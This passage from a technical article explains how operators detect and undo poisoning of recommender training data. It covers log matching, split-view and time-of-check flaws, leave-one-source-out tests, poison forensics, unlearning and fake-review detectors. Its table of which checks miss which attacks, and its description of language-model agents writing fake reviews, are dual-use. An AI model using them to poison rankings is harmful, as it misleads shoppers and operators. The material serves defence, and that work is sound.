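- a row in the file with no event in the log, which somebody has added;
- an event in the log with no row in the file, which somebody has removed;
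- a row whose user, item, rating or time differs from the log;
- an event ID that occurs twice in the file.

If the attacker overwrote 300 rows but kept their event IDs, the program reports 300 rows with the wrong contents. If the attacker also replaced the IDs with invented ones, it reports 300 rows with no matching event and 300 events with no matching row. A file without event IDs is harder to check because the program has to match rows by user, item and time, and a rounded timestamp can make a genuine row look false.

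Some mismatches are innocent, and these are mostly missing rows. A customer may have closed an account, a filter may have removed ratings by bots, or a rating that arrived at midnight may have missed the export. Each program that removes a row should record why. A row that no customer submitted rarely has a good explanation, so a sensible rule would block training if even one extra or altered row is unexplained, and have a person review missing rows when there are more than on a normal night.

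Checking a random sample is a poor substitute for checking every row. In a table of a million rows, a sample of 10,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one of 300 false rows, but only about a 40% chance if there are 50. A database can match all million rows in minutes, so sampling saves little time.

The table compares the checks for five versions of the attack. It assumes that the shop takes the expected row count from the log.

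| What the attacker does | Row count | Signature | Matching with the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 300 rows in the bucket | Exposes it | Exposes it | Exposes it |
| Overwrites 300 rows in the bucket | Misses it | Exposes it | Exposes it |
| Overwrites 300 rows before signing | Misses it | Misses it | Exposes it |
| Writes 300 false events into the log | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Rates ten books from each of 30 fake accounts | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

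Matching is only as reliable as the log, so the export program and the people who manage the bucket should have at most read access to it. The rating service should be able to add entries but not edit old ones. If an attacker controls the rating service, the log will contain the false events too. The shop can then compare the log with another system's records, such as payments or the web server's list of page requests. Three hundred ratings from customers who never loaded a page would stand out. An attacker could get past this comparison by falsifying the page requests too, but would have to break into a second system to do so.

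### The gap between checking and reading

If the training job verifies the nightly file at 00:29 and starts reading it at 00:30, someone who overwrites the file in between can still get 300 false rows into the model. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

The NSA, CISA, the FBI and their partners describe the same weakness in large public image collections, which they call split-view poisoning. Such a collection is often a list of web addresses. After the curator has checked the images, anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can replace the images hosted there. Gaining enough control of a collection to poison it effectively often costs about $1,000, and in one case cost as little as $60. The agencies recommend that curators publish a hash of every item, and that users check each item against its hash when they download the data and discard any that don't match.

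When the ratings file is stored in a bucket, the training job can use a version ID to make sure it reads the same contents it verified. Amazon's S3 can keep the old contents when somebody overwrites a file, and it gives each version an ID. The job looks up the ID once, then uses it both to verify the file and to read it. A later overwrite creates a new version and doesn't change the verified one. An attacker with enough permissions may be able to delete the verified version, but then the job stops with an error instead of reading false ratings.

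A job can also copy the file to its own disk, then verify and train on that copy. If the file is too large to copy, the job can verify each chunk as it arrives, as Stokes and colleagues propose for streamed data. Either way, the job trains on exactly the bytes it verified.

Personalize needs a different arrangement because its import job takes the location of a file or folder. The checking program can copy the verified version into a second bucket that nothing else can write to, and start the import from there. Personalize trains on its own copy of the files, so checking the bucket just before training would be too late, and would also miss ratings sent through the event API. To check both imported ratings and those from the API, the operator can regularly export the dataset from Personalize and match it to the event log.

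### Refusing a file

When verification fails at the start of a training run, NSA, CISA, FBI and partners advise the operator to abort the run and audit the whole database. For a recommender, stopping usually does little harm, because the old model stays in service and customers see slightly dated suggestions. But under a strict rule, an attacker who can damage the file every night can prevent the model from ever updating. The operator can limit this by training on the last version that passed while somebody investigates the new one. Whoever uploaded a rejected file shouldn't be able to approve it.

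A fixed timetable gives the attacker a further advantage. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times, so a vandal can make an edit just before a page is copied, leaving editors no time to correct it. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way, and suggest that publishers randomise the order of copying or freeze edits until someone has reviewed them. A shop that trains its model at 00:30 every night has a similar weakness. Holding new ratings for two days before training gives customers and staff some time to notice a stolen account or a strange upload. Ratings for new books then reach the model two days late, a delay that is probably acceptable for a bookshop but would be too long for a news site.

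### Cost and privacy

An ordinary server can hash a 40-megabyte rating file in less than a second, and it needs to produce only one signature a night. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, found that existing checks can cause significant delays with the largest datasets and models. They moved the work to graphics processors and report speeds orders of magnitude higher than on a conventional processor. A shop would need something similar only if its rating file were thousands of times larger.

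Storage and staff time cost more. A 100-byte provenance record takes up two and a half times as much space as the 40-byte rating it describes. Staff have to replace keys, investigate mismatches and persuade partners to sign their files. A small shop that can't do everything should probably start by matching rows to the event log, because this catches changes made before or after signing. The log must be one the attacker can't edit.

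The records also create a privacy risk, since they show when a customer was active and through which account or partner. NSA, CISA, the FBI and partner agencies recommend masking, which replaces sensitive values with realistic substitutes. A shop can replace each customer number with a random code and store the list linking codes to customers separately, where only a few investigators can use it. The agencies also mention differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of noise to data or to the answers drawn from it, making them somewhat less accurate. Noise suits published statistics better than event logs, because a row with a randomly altered rating would no longer match the original.

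Hashing a customer's rating doesn't make it anonymous. With 20,000 customers, 20,000 books and five possible ratings, there are only two billion combinations, and a computer can hash them all in minutes and see which one matches. The root of a Merkle tree reveals nothing useful, but each proof for a single row also discloses the hash of a neighbouring row. The shop can prevent this guessing by adding a long random value to every row before hashing it.

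Partners may be unwilling to share their customers' records. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes proposals for cryptographically proving a dataset's statistical properties without revealing its records. A partner might use such a proof to show that no book received more than 1% of the partner's new ratings. This would limit how strongly the partner's data could push one book, though the ratings could still be false.

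Deleting data is awkward when nobody can rewrite the ledger. The agencies accept that operators may need to delete old material, and a customer may have a legal right to demand it. The ledger should therefore contain only hashes of whole files, while the ratings stay in ordinary storage. When Ana asks the shop to delete her data, it removes her rows and signs a new manifest that includes the reason for the change. If the event log only allows additions, the shop can't remove her entries from it. One solution is to encrypt each customer's entries with a separate key and destroy that key on request. The matching program then needs a record that Ana's entries are no longer readable, or it will report her missing rows as an attack.

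## Finding and removing poisoned batches

If a partner's staff invent ratings and sign them with a valid key, the file will pass every check on its origin. Provenance records are still useful because they divide the ratings into data segments, such as all those uploaded under one key. False ratings tend to come in groups from a few sources, and a group is easier to detect than a single false rating.

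### Training with and without each source

Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, describe two algorithms that test data one source at a time. They had sensor networks in mind, where an attacker might control a few devices but not all. Both algorithms rely on provenance records that the attacker can't forge.

The first algorithm needs some trusted data, which somebody has checked by hand or which comes from a tightly controlled source. It works as follows:

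1. Set the trusted data aside and divide the rest by source.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted data and another on the same data without one of the sources.
3. Measure the accuracy of both models on the trusted data.
4. If the model without the source is more accurate, flag the source and delete its data.
5. Repeat with the next source, using whatever data remains.

Many operators have no trusted data, so they have to measure accuracy on data that may be false. The second algorithm randomly assigns half of each source's data to a training set and half to an evaluation set. To test a source, it trains one model with that source's training half and one without it. It then scores both models on the evaluation set, excluding that source's evaluation half. If it flags the source, it permanently removes both halves.

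A small simulation shows why the suspect source must also be removed from the evaluation set. Baracaldo and colleagues generated 200 honest data points, each with a number and a label of 1 or 0. Positive numbers were more likely to have the label 1, so the best dividing line between the labels was at 0. A compromised source then added 30 false points, ten at the number 10 and twenty at the number 1, all labelled 0. A model trained on half of the combined data put the dividing line at 2.84. Without the false points, the line was at −0.20, very close to the best position.

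Yet the measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%, because the evaluation set still contained false points at the number 1. The poisoned model labelled everything below 2.84 as 0, which matched the labels on those points, while the better model's correct predictions were counted as errors. When the researchers also removed the source's data from the evaluation set, accuracy rose to 93% and the algorithm flagged the source. The 82% appears to include the false evaluation points. If half of the false points were in the evaluation set, the poisoned model would have scored about 84% on the genuine points alone. The fairest comparison is therefore probably 84% with 93%, and the algorithm would still have flagged the source on that basis.

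### How well it worked

Baracaldo and colleagues compared their first algorithm with Calibrated RONI, an improved version of Reject on Negative Impact (RONI). RONI also checks whether data makes a model worse, but it tests individual points instead of whole sources. A single false point often changes the model too little to notice.

In one experiment, ten honest devices and two compromised ones supplied data to a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The attack reduced its accuracy by about 20%. Testing by source began to help at 120 trusted data points, and with 280 it brought accuracy close to that of a model trained only on honest data. Calibrated RONI performed poorly even with more trusted data. It did better against a different attack on a model that recognises handwritten digits, but testing by source still worked better.

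The method assumes that most sources are honest. When each device supplied 100 points, it outperformed Calibrated RONI with 10% to 40% of the devices compromised, but neither method helped at 50% or more. By then, both models that the algorithm compares have learned largely from false data. With fewer points per device, however, the defence still improved accuracy in the same paper with 60% of the devices compromised. A follow-up by Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, reports some improvement at up to 70%, using a more careful threshold. Without trusted data, the method is much weaker, and in the follow-up it was no better than no defence once 25% of the data was false.

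One source of false data can also hide another. In another simulation from the follow-up, source A added 40 false points at the number 5 and source B added 40 at 2.5, all labelled 0. A looked honest because removing its data lowered the measured accuracy from 89% to 78%. The accuracy fell because B's false points in the evaluation set favoured the poisoned model. B's false points could make an honest source look guilty in the same way.

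B remained detectable, so the researchers recommend rechecking the other sources whenever the algorithm flags one. With 40 sources, this would increase the number of tests from 40 to as many as 820 if another source were flagged in every round.

### Using hit ratios instead of accuracy

Neither algorithm would work well on a push attack without changes. The simulated attacks were meant to make a classifier less accurate, while a push attack barely affects accuracy. The compromised devices in the experiments also sent only false data. A real bookshop's upload key may deliver thousands of genuine ratings along with the false ones, so removing all of its data could make the model slightly less accurate, in which case the key would pass the original test.

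The idea of training with and without each source still applies if the operator measures something else. The follow-up itself says that the choice of measure should depend on the purpose of the model and the attacker's goals. For a push attack, a suitable measure is the change in each item's hit ratio:

change = hit ratio with all segments − hit ratio without the suspect segment

The operator calculates this for every item in the catalogue because they don't know which one is the target. A large positive change means that many of the item's recommendations depend on one source. The test measures what the model recommends, not whether the recommendations are right, so it doesn't need trusted ratings.

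Both hit ratios must cover the same customers. Those who appear only in the suspect segment have no recommendations once the segment is removed, so the operator should leave them out of both. This also excludes any fabricated customers in the segment, much as the second algorithm removes the suspect source from its evaluation set.

Baracaldo and colleagues tested only classifiers, so their results don't show how well the hit-ratio version would work. An operator should first test it on an isolated copy of the model, using fabricated profiles whose source is known.

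### An example with 40 upload keys

The figures in this example are invented. Forty small bookshops share one recommendation model, which shows each customer ten books. Every shop uploads its ratings with its own key. Each shop has 500 customers and 10,000 genuine ratings, for a total of 20,000 customers and 400,000 ratings. Someone with access to key 17 adds 100 fabricated profiles of 30 ratings each to promote an obscure book.

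The operator trains the model once on all the data and then 40 more times, leaving out a different key each time. For each omitted key, the table shows the book that drops the most places on the lists of the other 39 shops' customers. The model trained on all the data has a mean absolute error of 0.740.

| Key left out | Mean absolute error | Book that loses most places | Lists with the key | Lists without it |
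|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.741 | Obscure book | 510 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.742 | Gardening handbook | 430 | 190 |
| Each of the other 38 | 0.740–0.742 | Various | – | 30 to 85 fewer |

Without key 17, the model's error rises slightly, so the error gives no reason to suspect the key. But the obscure book also disappears from all but one list, and the resulting change in hit ratio leaves little doubt that something about the key is unusual.

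Key 8 also stands out, but only because it belongs to a garden-centre shop whose customers really do buy the handbook. Leaving out key 8 lowers the hit ratios of several dozen other gardening books as well, while leaving out key 17 has a large effect on only one title. When leaving out a key causes a large change, the operator should therefore check the ratings and their provenance records before deleting anything.

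Those records can also reduce how much the operator needs to delete. Suppose all 100 fabricated profiles arrived in the same nightly file. The operator can repeat the test with that file as the segment and, if the result is the same, delete only that file. The shop then keeps its 10,000 genuine ratings.

### Separating poison from noise

The 2017 version of the algorithm flags a source if leaving it out improves accuracy at all. But leaving out an honest source also changes accuracy slightly by chance. If those changes were equally likely to go up or down, the algorithm would flag about 20 of 40 honest sources.

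Deleting honest data can do more damage than the attack. In one of the 2017 experiments, with 10% of the devices compromised and 50 points from each, the defence lowered the model's accuracy from 85.8% to 83.4%. Baracaldo and colleagues warn that defenders must choose the segment size carefully, because wrongly removing an honest segment can be very harmful.

The follow-up sets the threshold by measuring how accuracy changes when an honest segment is missing. In each of 20 trials, the researchers trained models with and without one segment's worth of trusted data and recorded the difference in accuracy. They then flagged only sources whose removal improved accuracy by more than the average difference plus one standard deviation, a measure of how much the differences vary. If the differences follow a bell curve, this threshold would still flag about 16% of honest sources, or six of 40 keys.

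The hit-ratio test has more chances of a false alarm because it uses the largest change among thousands of books. The operator can allow for this with mock keys, which are random groups of 500 customers drawn from all 40 shops. The operator leaves out one group at a time and records the largest loss for any book.

Suppose the largest loss for each of 20 mock keys is between 35 and 90 lists. Keys 8 and 17 lose 240 and 509, well above that range, while none of the other 38 keys loses more than 85. But if harmless keys behave like mock keys, each has a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding all 20 mock keys, so about two out of 40 harmless keys would do so by chance. With 200 mock keys, the expected number falls to 0.2. A precaution that takes less computation is to investigate only losses large enough to matter to the business, such as those above 100 lists.

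Real upload keys vary in size. Removing a large one changes more recommendations than removing a small one, so each mock key should contain about as many customers as the key under test.

### The cost of retraining

If one training run takes 20 minutes, the 41 runs in the example take just under 14 hours on one machine. Repeating each run five times to average out the random variation takes almost three days. RONI trains at least one model for every data point, so testing all 400,000 ratings this way would take about 15 years.

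The runs don't depend on each other, so ten machines could finish the 41 runs in under two hours. The operator can also run each test once and repeat only those with a large or borderline result. After the first full test, the operator only needs to test new batches before they enter training.

If a particular book already looks suspicious, the operator can find the source by binary search. Retraining without the ratings from 20 of the 40 keys shows whether the source is among them, and the operator then splits whichever half contains it. Six rounds are enough to find a single source. If the model takes a day to train, the operator can screen first with a smaller model, although this may miss an attack designed for the full one.

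### An attacker with many sources

The attacker in the example used one key. If the same 100 profiles had come through 20 keys, five from each, leaving out any one key might reduce the number of lists that include the book from 510 to 475. That drop of 35 is no larger than the drops from leaving out harmless keys.

Leaving out one key at a time can also miss two poisoned keys when either is enough to promote the book on its own. Suppose keys 17 and 23 each contain 200 fabricated profiles, and the book appears on 1,220 lists. If the operator leaves out only one of these keys, the book still appears on 1,150 lists, because extra profiles add little once it has reached most of the lists it can reach. The drop of 70 is below the operator's limit of 100, so the test flags neither key. Leaving out both would expose the attack, but there are 780 possible pairs to test.

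The follow-up suggests a way to magnify the effect of a small segment. The operator picks 10 to 20 segments at random, trains a model on them with and without the suspect segment, and repeats this with other random selections. Five fabricated profiles are 0.025% of all 20,000 customers, but 0.1% of the 5,000 customers in ten shops. This helps when one poisoned segment is hard to notice among many honest ones, but less when half the segments contain poison, because the random selections will include some of them too.

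In that case, grouping the ratings by upload week or network address, rather than by key, may work better. An attacker who controls 20 keys may still upload everything in the same week or from the same address. If everything arrived in one week, leaving out that week's ratings would remove all 100 profiles together. The operator can also check the obscure book's ratings directly, without retraining. The book has only six genuine ratings, so 100 new ones from 20 shops within a week would be conspicuous.

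### Tracing the false rows

An operator who suspects that the live model is already poisoned should stop scheduled training, automatic deployment and any feature that learns from live events. The operator should then block the suspect key and copy the current data, models and logs, because a hasty clean-up can destroy evidence. Filtering the target item out of recommendations protects customers in the meantime. But *Neighborhood-Aware Unlearning for Generative Recommendation* (Lubitzsch, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a filter doesn't change the model, which may still rank the hidden item highly.

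The operator can start tracing from the target item's ratings and their provenance records. In the bookshop example, these lead to 100 customers from a single file sent with key 17. Because the attacker may have been promoting other books too, the operator should then check all the other ratings from those customers, the rest of the file, and everything else sent with that key since the first false row.

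This approach can fail if records are missing, or if the attacker promoted the item without rating it, by editing the histories of people who had genuinely rated it. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*, offer a method that starts from one wrong output and works back to the training data responsible. It has four steps:

1. Estimate how each training example affected the model's parameters, and divide the examples into two clusters with similar effects.
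2. Adjust a copy of the model so that it behaves roughly as if it had never learned from one of the clusters.
3. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong output as the original was, treat that cluster as innocent and drop it from the search.
4. Divide the remaining examples again, and stop when there is nothing more to drop.

In one image experiment, the poisoned model's loss on the wrong output was 0.09. A low loss means the model confidently gives that output. The loss fell to 0.02 after the researchers removed an innocent cluster and rose to 6.91 after they removed a poisoned one. The large difference made the innocent clusters easy to identify.

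Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, at least 98.4% of the examples the method flagged were false, and it found at least 96.8% of the false examples. A search took between 2 minutes and 3.5 hours. Attackers who knew about the method and tried to defeat it reduced these percentages by less than four percentage points.

Shan and colleagues tested classifiers for images and malware, so the method's accuracy on recommenders is unknown. In several of their experiments, 10% of the training data was false, while 100 fabricated profiles are 0.5% of 20,000 customers. A version for recommenders could start from a top-N list that contains the target and look for groups of users whose removal doesn't lower the target's score. It would identify only the false rows, so the operator would still need the provenance records to find out who sent them.

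Finding only some of the false data may achieve little. *Delta-Influence* (2024), which presents a method for tracing false training data, describes an earlier experiment on a simple attack in which removing half the manipulated data and retraining failed to get rid of the poisoning. If the operator has good reason to think that a batch is fabricated, removing all of it is therefore safer than removing only the most suspicious rows.

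### Restoring the data and retraining

Deleting the known false rows from the current store is quick, but it leaves behind any that the search missed and can't restore genuine ratings that the attacker overwrote. Starting from the last verified snapshot taken before the first false row arrived is safer. If the first false row dates from 3 September and the operator discovers the attack on 24 September, the snapshot might be from 2 September. The operator then uses the protected event log to add the ratings that arrived after the snapshot, leaving out the suspect segments.

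Next, the operator trains a new model from scratch on the restored data, which may be slow. For *ERASE*, Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter (2026) interviewed senior team leaders at European companies whose recommenders have millions of users. The team leaders said that deleting data changed the model only at the next weekly or monthly retraining, which could take up to a day.

Machine unlearning is meant to avoid the wait by adjusting the trained model to behave as if it had been trained without certain data. *ERASE* tests seven such methods. In its spam experiments, fake users clicked on random items and on items they wanted to promote, adding interactions equal to 1% of the training set. The researchers then removed the data of 256 fake users at a time. On one shopping dataset, the best method gave recommendations as good as those of a retrained model, while the worst reduced their quality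 by almost 100%. On a music dataset, the best method's recommendations were 4.6% worse than those of a retrained model.

These results measure overall recommendation quality and don't show whether the promoted items disappeared from users' lists. Lubitzsch, Tang and colleagues measured this directly in a later study. They attacked a model that recommends items by generating a short code for each one, and similar items share parts of their codes. The fake users amounted to 1% of users and promoted one item at a time. The researchers compared the promoted item's hit ratio after unlearning with its hit ratio in a model retrained without the fake users.

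Fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the poisoned model on genuine data, did not reliably remove the promotion. On a dataset of toys, the promoted item's hit ratio differed from its hit ratio in the retrained model by an average of 0.22 percentage points before fine-tuning and 0.82 afterwards. The researchers' own method, NAU, reduced the difference to 0.07 points while keeping about 97% of the retrained model's recommendation quality.

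That result shows that NAU removed the promotion, but not that it restored the recommendations the item deserved. The retrained models put the promoted toy on 0.07% of lists on average, because some people had a genuine reason to see it. A method that banned the toy would therefore also differ from retraining by 0.07 points. The same is nearly true of the other two datasets.

Unlearning can also harm products similar to the target. In an experiment with beauty products, a standard method kept 97% of the retrained model's quality overall, but only 87% for items whose codes began the same way as the target's. In a bookshop, removing a push attack on one gardening book might worsen recommendations of other gardening books while the overall figure stayed high.

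Unlearning is still attractive because it is fast. In a related test on removing unwanted products, NAU took 3.7 seconds and retraining took almost five hours. An operator could use unlearning as a stopgap, but five hours is a reasonable wait for a clean model, especially as the model from before the attack can serve customers in the meantime. Results for other kinds of model are another reason not to rely on unlearning alone. *MUBox* (2025) found that unlearning's success in removing poison from image classifiers varied considerably with the type and setting of the attack.

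Before the new model goes live, the operator should recheck the target's hit ratio. The best comparison is with the model from before the attack, allowing for genuine ratings since then, because the correct value may be above zero. Comparing list counts for the whole catalogue may reveal other targets. The operator should also repeat the segment test, because removing one poisoned source can make another detectable.

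### Genuine ratings influenced by the attack

Deleting every fabricated row may not return the data to what it would have been without the attack. While the poisoned model was live, real customers saw the target, and some of them clicked on it, bought it and rated it. Their ratings have correct provenance records and express real opinions, but many would not exist without the attack.

Some of these ratings may also be too high, because people tend to rate towards the prediction they see, as Cosley and colleagues found in *Is seeing believing?* (2003). Lam and Riedl therefore called push attacks potentially "doubly dangerous", since misled customers may go on to influence others. They add that people may have changed only the ratings they gave and not their opinions, but the model learns from the ratings either way.

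The one-factor model from earlier shows how much difference this could make. Suppose the obscure book has six genuine ratings of 2, the overall mean is 3, and λ and every user's factor are 1. Before the attack, the predicted rating is 3 − 6 ÷ 7 = 2.14. During the attack, 13 real customers buy the book and give it an average of 3.5. After the operator deletes every fabricated row, those 13 ratings remain, and the prediction is 3 + (−6 + 6.5) ÷ 20 = 3.03.

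If those 13 customers would have given the book an average of 3 without seeing an inflated prediction, the result would have been 2.70. The false prediction would account for about 0.3 of a star, and the rest of the increase would come from the opinions of 13 people who would probably never have found the book otherwise. The operator can't separate these two effects, because nobody knows how those customers would have rated the book without the inflated prediction.

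The effect can then sustain itself. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes how items receive feedback only when the system recommends them, and that feedback shapes the next model. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) explains more generally that the ratings collected at any time depend on all earlier recommendations. If 13 extra ratings are enough to keep the obscure book on some lists, it will keep collecting ratings that comparable books cannot receive because they aren't recommended.

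The same feedback can distort the tests the operator uses to judge the repair. If the held-back ratings come from the weeks of the attack, they include unusually many ratings of the target item, and a model that still favours that item may score better than it should. Ratings from before the attack make a safer test set.

To find the affected ratings, the operator needs a record of which recommendations each customer saw. The operator can then mark every rating of the target book by a customer who had seen the poisoned model recommend it. Deleting these ratings permanently would be unfair to the customers and possibly to the book, since some customers may really have liked it. It is better to train one model with the marked ratings and one without, and compare the book's hit ratios.

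Collecting some data that doesn't depend on the model's choices also helps. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) reports that a deployed model at Pinterest, an image-sharing site, had shaped its own training data so strongly that new models couldn't beat it. Engineers began showing random, unranked results for a small share of requests. Models trained only on responses to those results performed better, despite having much less data. A bookshop could reserve one place on a few customers' lists for a randomly chosen book.

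Filling some recommendation places at random would produce few ratings for any one obscure book, so it is more useful as a permanent practice than as an emergency measure. If the target book is still recommended only because of ratings marked as coming from customers who saw the false recommendation, the shop can leave those ratings out of training until enough other customers have rated the book.

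## Limiting false ratings from genuine accounts

Provenance checks can't stop a real customer from giving a book five stars for money. To deal with such ratings, the shop has to look for signs of fraud in the ratings themselves or limit the influence of any small group of ratings.

### The market in fake reviews

*Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes how sellers and business owners offer free products or commissions in exchange for five-star reviews on Amazon and Google Maps, often recruiting reviewers through Facebook. Specialised websites organise the same trade using groups of people or bots.

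Fake reviews are cheap. Global News' *True or false?* reports that some providers advertise 100 reviews for $180, or $1.80 each. Walsh reports in *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews* that an undercover investigation by the British consumer group Which? found brokers selling reviews for as little as £4.

A case in Singapore illustrates how professional the trade in fake reviews has become. In September 2026, Singapore's competition regulator acted against a provider that had sold them to about 100 businesses. According to The Straits Times' *Competition watchdog takes action against fake review provider, 45 businesses*, the provider recruited people on Telegram, paid them to post, and used generative AI to vary the writing. Buyers could use a calculator to work out how many five-star reviews they needed to reach a chosen rating.

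Nobody knows how many reviews are fake. Global News cites a 2023 British government report, which estimated that 11% to 15% of reviews in three common product categories on shopping sites were probably fake. These sources all deal with reviews that shoppers read, and none examines a recommendation model. But a shop that trains its model on the star ratings in those reviews would also be training it on the fake ratings.

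In the earlier example of 40 bookshops, 100 fabricated profiles put an obscure book on 510 lists. Buying 100 ratings from other people's accounts would cost $180 at the advertised price. If those people are real customers, their own histories would serve as the filler ratings.

### Statistics for single accounts and groups

Some detectors learn from labelled examples of past attacks, while others look for unusual patterns without labels. Many of both kinds use simple statistics about each account. One of the oldest is Rating Deviation from Mean Agreement (RDMA), which Chirita, Nejdl and Zamfir introduced in 2005:

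RDMA = (1 ÷ n) × Σ(|rating − item's average| ÷ number of ratings the item has)

Here n is the number of items the user has rated, and the sum runs over those items. A user gets a high score when their ratings differ from other people's on items that few have rated, as in a push attack on an obscure book.

Suppose an ordinary customer has rated ten books, each with 100 ratings, and was one star away from the average every time. Each book contributes 1 ÷ 100, so the customer's RDMA is 0.010. A fabricated profile has nine ratings like these and a 5 for an obscure book that six honest readers each gave a 2. The false rating brings the book to seven ratings and an average of 2.43. It contributes 2.57 ÷ 7 = 0.37, so the profile's RDMA is 0.046, more than four times the ordinary customer's.

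A larger attack is harder to detect this way. With 20 such profiles, the book has 26 ratings and an average of 4.31, so the false ratings are close to the average. Each fabricated profile scores only 0.012, while the six honest readers score 0.018 if their other ratings are ordinary, so the detector would flag the honest readers first. An operator can avoid this by using the book's average and rating count from before the recent surge, though a new book has no earlier ratings.

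RDMA is also poor at detecting a customer who sells a single rating. If that customer has rated 199 other books in the ordinary way, one false rating of the obscure book gives them an RDMA of 0.012, barely above normal.

Paid reviewers may be easier to find as a group, because people who take work from the same broker will rate some of the same products. If two customers each pick 30 books at random from a catalogue of 20,000, they will share 0.045 books on average. A group of 20,000 such customers contains about 200 million pairs, but on average fewer than one pair would share five or more books. Real readers don't choose at random, and fans of one author may share a dozen titles, so the operator should give most weight to shared books that are obscure and otherwise unrelated.

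### A graph detector tested on language-model agents

Graph methods look for groups by treating users and items as a network. *TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) links users to the reviews they wrote, reviews to the items they describe, and users to the items they rated, and records a time for each link. A neural network uses these links to compute a description of each user, then combines it with a summary of the review texts and the time between that user's reviews. It scores each user from 0 to 1 and flags anyone above 0.5.

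The researchers tested this detector on four datasets and five kinds of attack, with fake users amounting to 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the genuine ones. In the hardest attack, Agent4SR, a language model invents a persona for each fake user and writes reviews to match. TH-GNN caught 83% to 84% of these users and wrongly flagged 4.4% of genuine ones. The best detector that used only text caught about 75% and wrongly flagged 9.6%. (They did not test AGAS or IndirectAD.)

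Timing was the most useful clue. Without it, TH-GNN's false alarms across all attacks rose from 4.1% to 6.5% when fake users made up 1% of all users. A system that copies this approach should use the times when its server received the ratings rather than timestamps supplied with them.

Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. The main measure, F1, combines the share of fake users caught with the share of flags that are correct. At a 1% rate of fake users, Swarup and colleagues report an F1 of 0.872, with 89.6% of fake users caught and 4.1% false alarms. But with 1,000 genuine users and ten fake ones, those rates would produce about nine correct flags and 41 wrong ones, for an F1 of only 0.30. The reported figures would be consistent if about a fifth of the tested users were fake. An operator should measure both error rates on its own data before relying on a detector like this.

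The tests also differ from the trade in which real customers sell single ratings. The target items came from the most popular tenth of each catalogue, and each fake profile could rate up to 10% of all items, or about 15,200 books in the largest dataset. A customer who sells one rating of an obscure book leaves far less to detect.

### How detectors fail on copied histories

In *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026), the same three researchers examined when a detector's results deserve trust. Many detectors work from embeddings, the lists of numbers a recommender uses to represent each user. The researchers fitted a Bayesian model to such embeddings to estimate how suspicious each user is and how certain that estimate is. They measured the model's success by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random fake user as more suspicious than a random genuine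 one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

On MovieLens data, the detector scored between 0.94 and 1.00 against invented profiles, but between 0.48 and 0.51, no better than chance, against profiles that closely copied real users' histories. It was also overconfident, and its predicted probabilities differed from the true frequencies by an average of 37 percentage points.

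LightGCN, the recommender that produced the embeddings, records which items people rated but not the ratings they gave, so a copied history looks almost the same as the original. Swarup and colleagues prove more generally that if a representation makes fake and genuine users look identical, no detector that uses only that representation can beat chance.

A much simpler check on the raw data did find the copies. For each pair of users, it divides the number of items both have rated by the number either has rated. If one user has rated 100 items and another has rated the same 100 plus two more, the score is 100 ÷ 102 = 0.98, which is very high for two strangers. Flagging users who had rated nearly the same items as someone else reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.97, but the average precision was only 0.50 to 0.57, meaning that roughly half the flags were right when averaged over strict and loose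 thresholds. The check wouldn't catch a real customer paid to leave false ratings, because that customer's history doesn't closely match anyone else's.

The researchers acknowledge several limits to the audit. They used three existing datasets and no live service. Copied histories did much less damage on two of the datasets, where the detector still scored about 0.81 and 0.85, and the researchers can't explain the difference. They also ran only two of their five attack levels on those two datasets. They compared the detector with one classical detector based on rating statistics and no modern ones, so the audit doesn't show how TH-GNN would perform against copied histories.

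### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 500 are fake. A detector catches 95% of the fake accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones. It therefore flags 475 fake accounts and 9,995 genuine ones, so fewer than 5% of its 10,470 flags are correct. If staff took two minutes to review each flagged account, they would need about 350 hours and would spend most of that time on genuine accounts.

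At the error rates TH-GNN achieved against Agent4SR, the same service would get about 420 correct flags and 44,000 wrong ones. With a detection rate of 95%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 2,100 for half the flags to be right.

The same detector's flags are far more reliable where fraud is common. Suppose 11% of the 1,000,000 reviews in a product category are fake, the lower end of the British estimate. If the detector has the same error rates for reviews, it correctly flags 104,500 and wrongly flags 8,900, so 92% of its flags are right. It therefore makes sense to begin with the categories where the operator has already found fraud.

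A second clue also helps if it doesn't depend on the first. In the example with 500 fake accounts, the operator could keep only flagged accounts that gave a high rating to a book whose list count had just jumped. If all 475 flagged fake accounts meet this test and 2% of the wrongly flagged customers do, 675 accounts remain and 70% of them are fake. An operator can get such a clue by comparing list counts or running the segment tests.

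The operator's response to a flag should depend on how often flags are wrong. Leaving a suspicious rating out of the next training run does little harm to an honest customer, and the operator can reverse it, while closing the account does much more harm. Even leaving out ratings may be unfair to unusual books, because statistics such as RDMA tend to flag people who disagree with the majority about items with few ratings. Leaving out 1% of all ratings may hardly affect the model's accuracy, but it could remove half of an obscure book's high ratings.

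### Adversarial training

An operator can also leave all the ratings in and train the model to be less sensitive to false ones. Adversarial collaborative filtering does this by training the model to work even when its factors are slightly wrong. Instead of minimising the usual error L(θ), it minimises

L(θ) + w × L(θ + Δ)

where θ stands for the model's factors, Δ is the change to them that does the most harm within a set size limit, and w sets how much that worst case matters.

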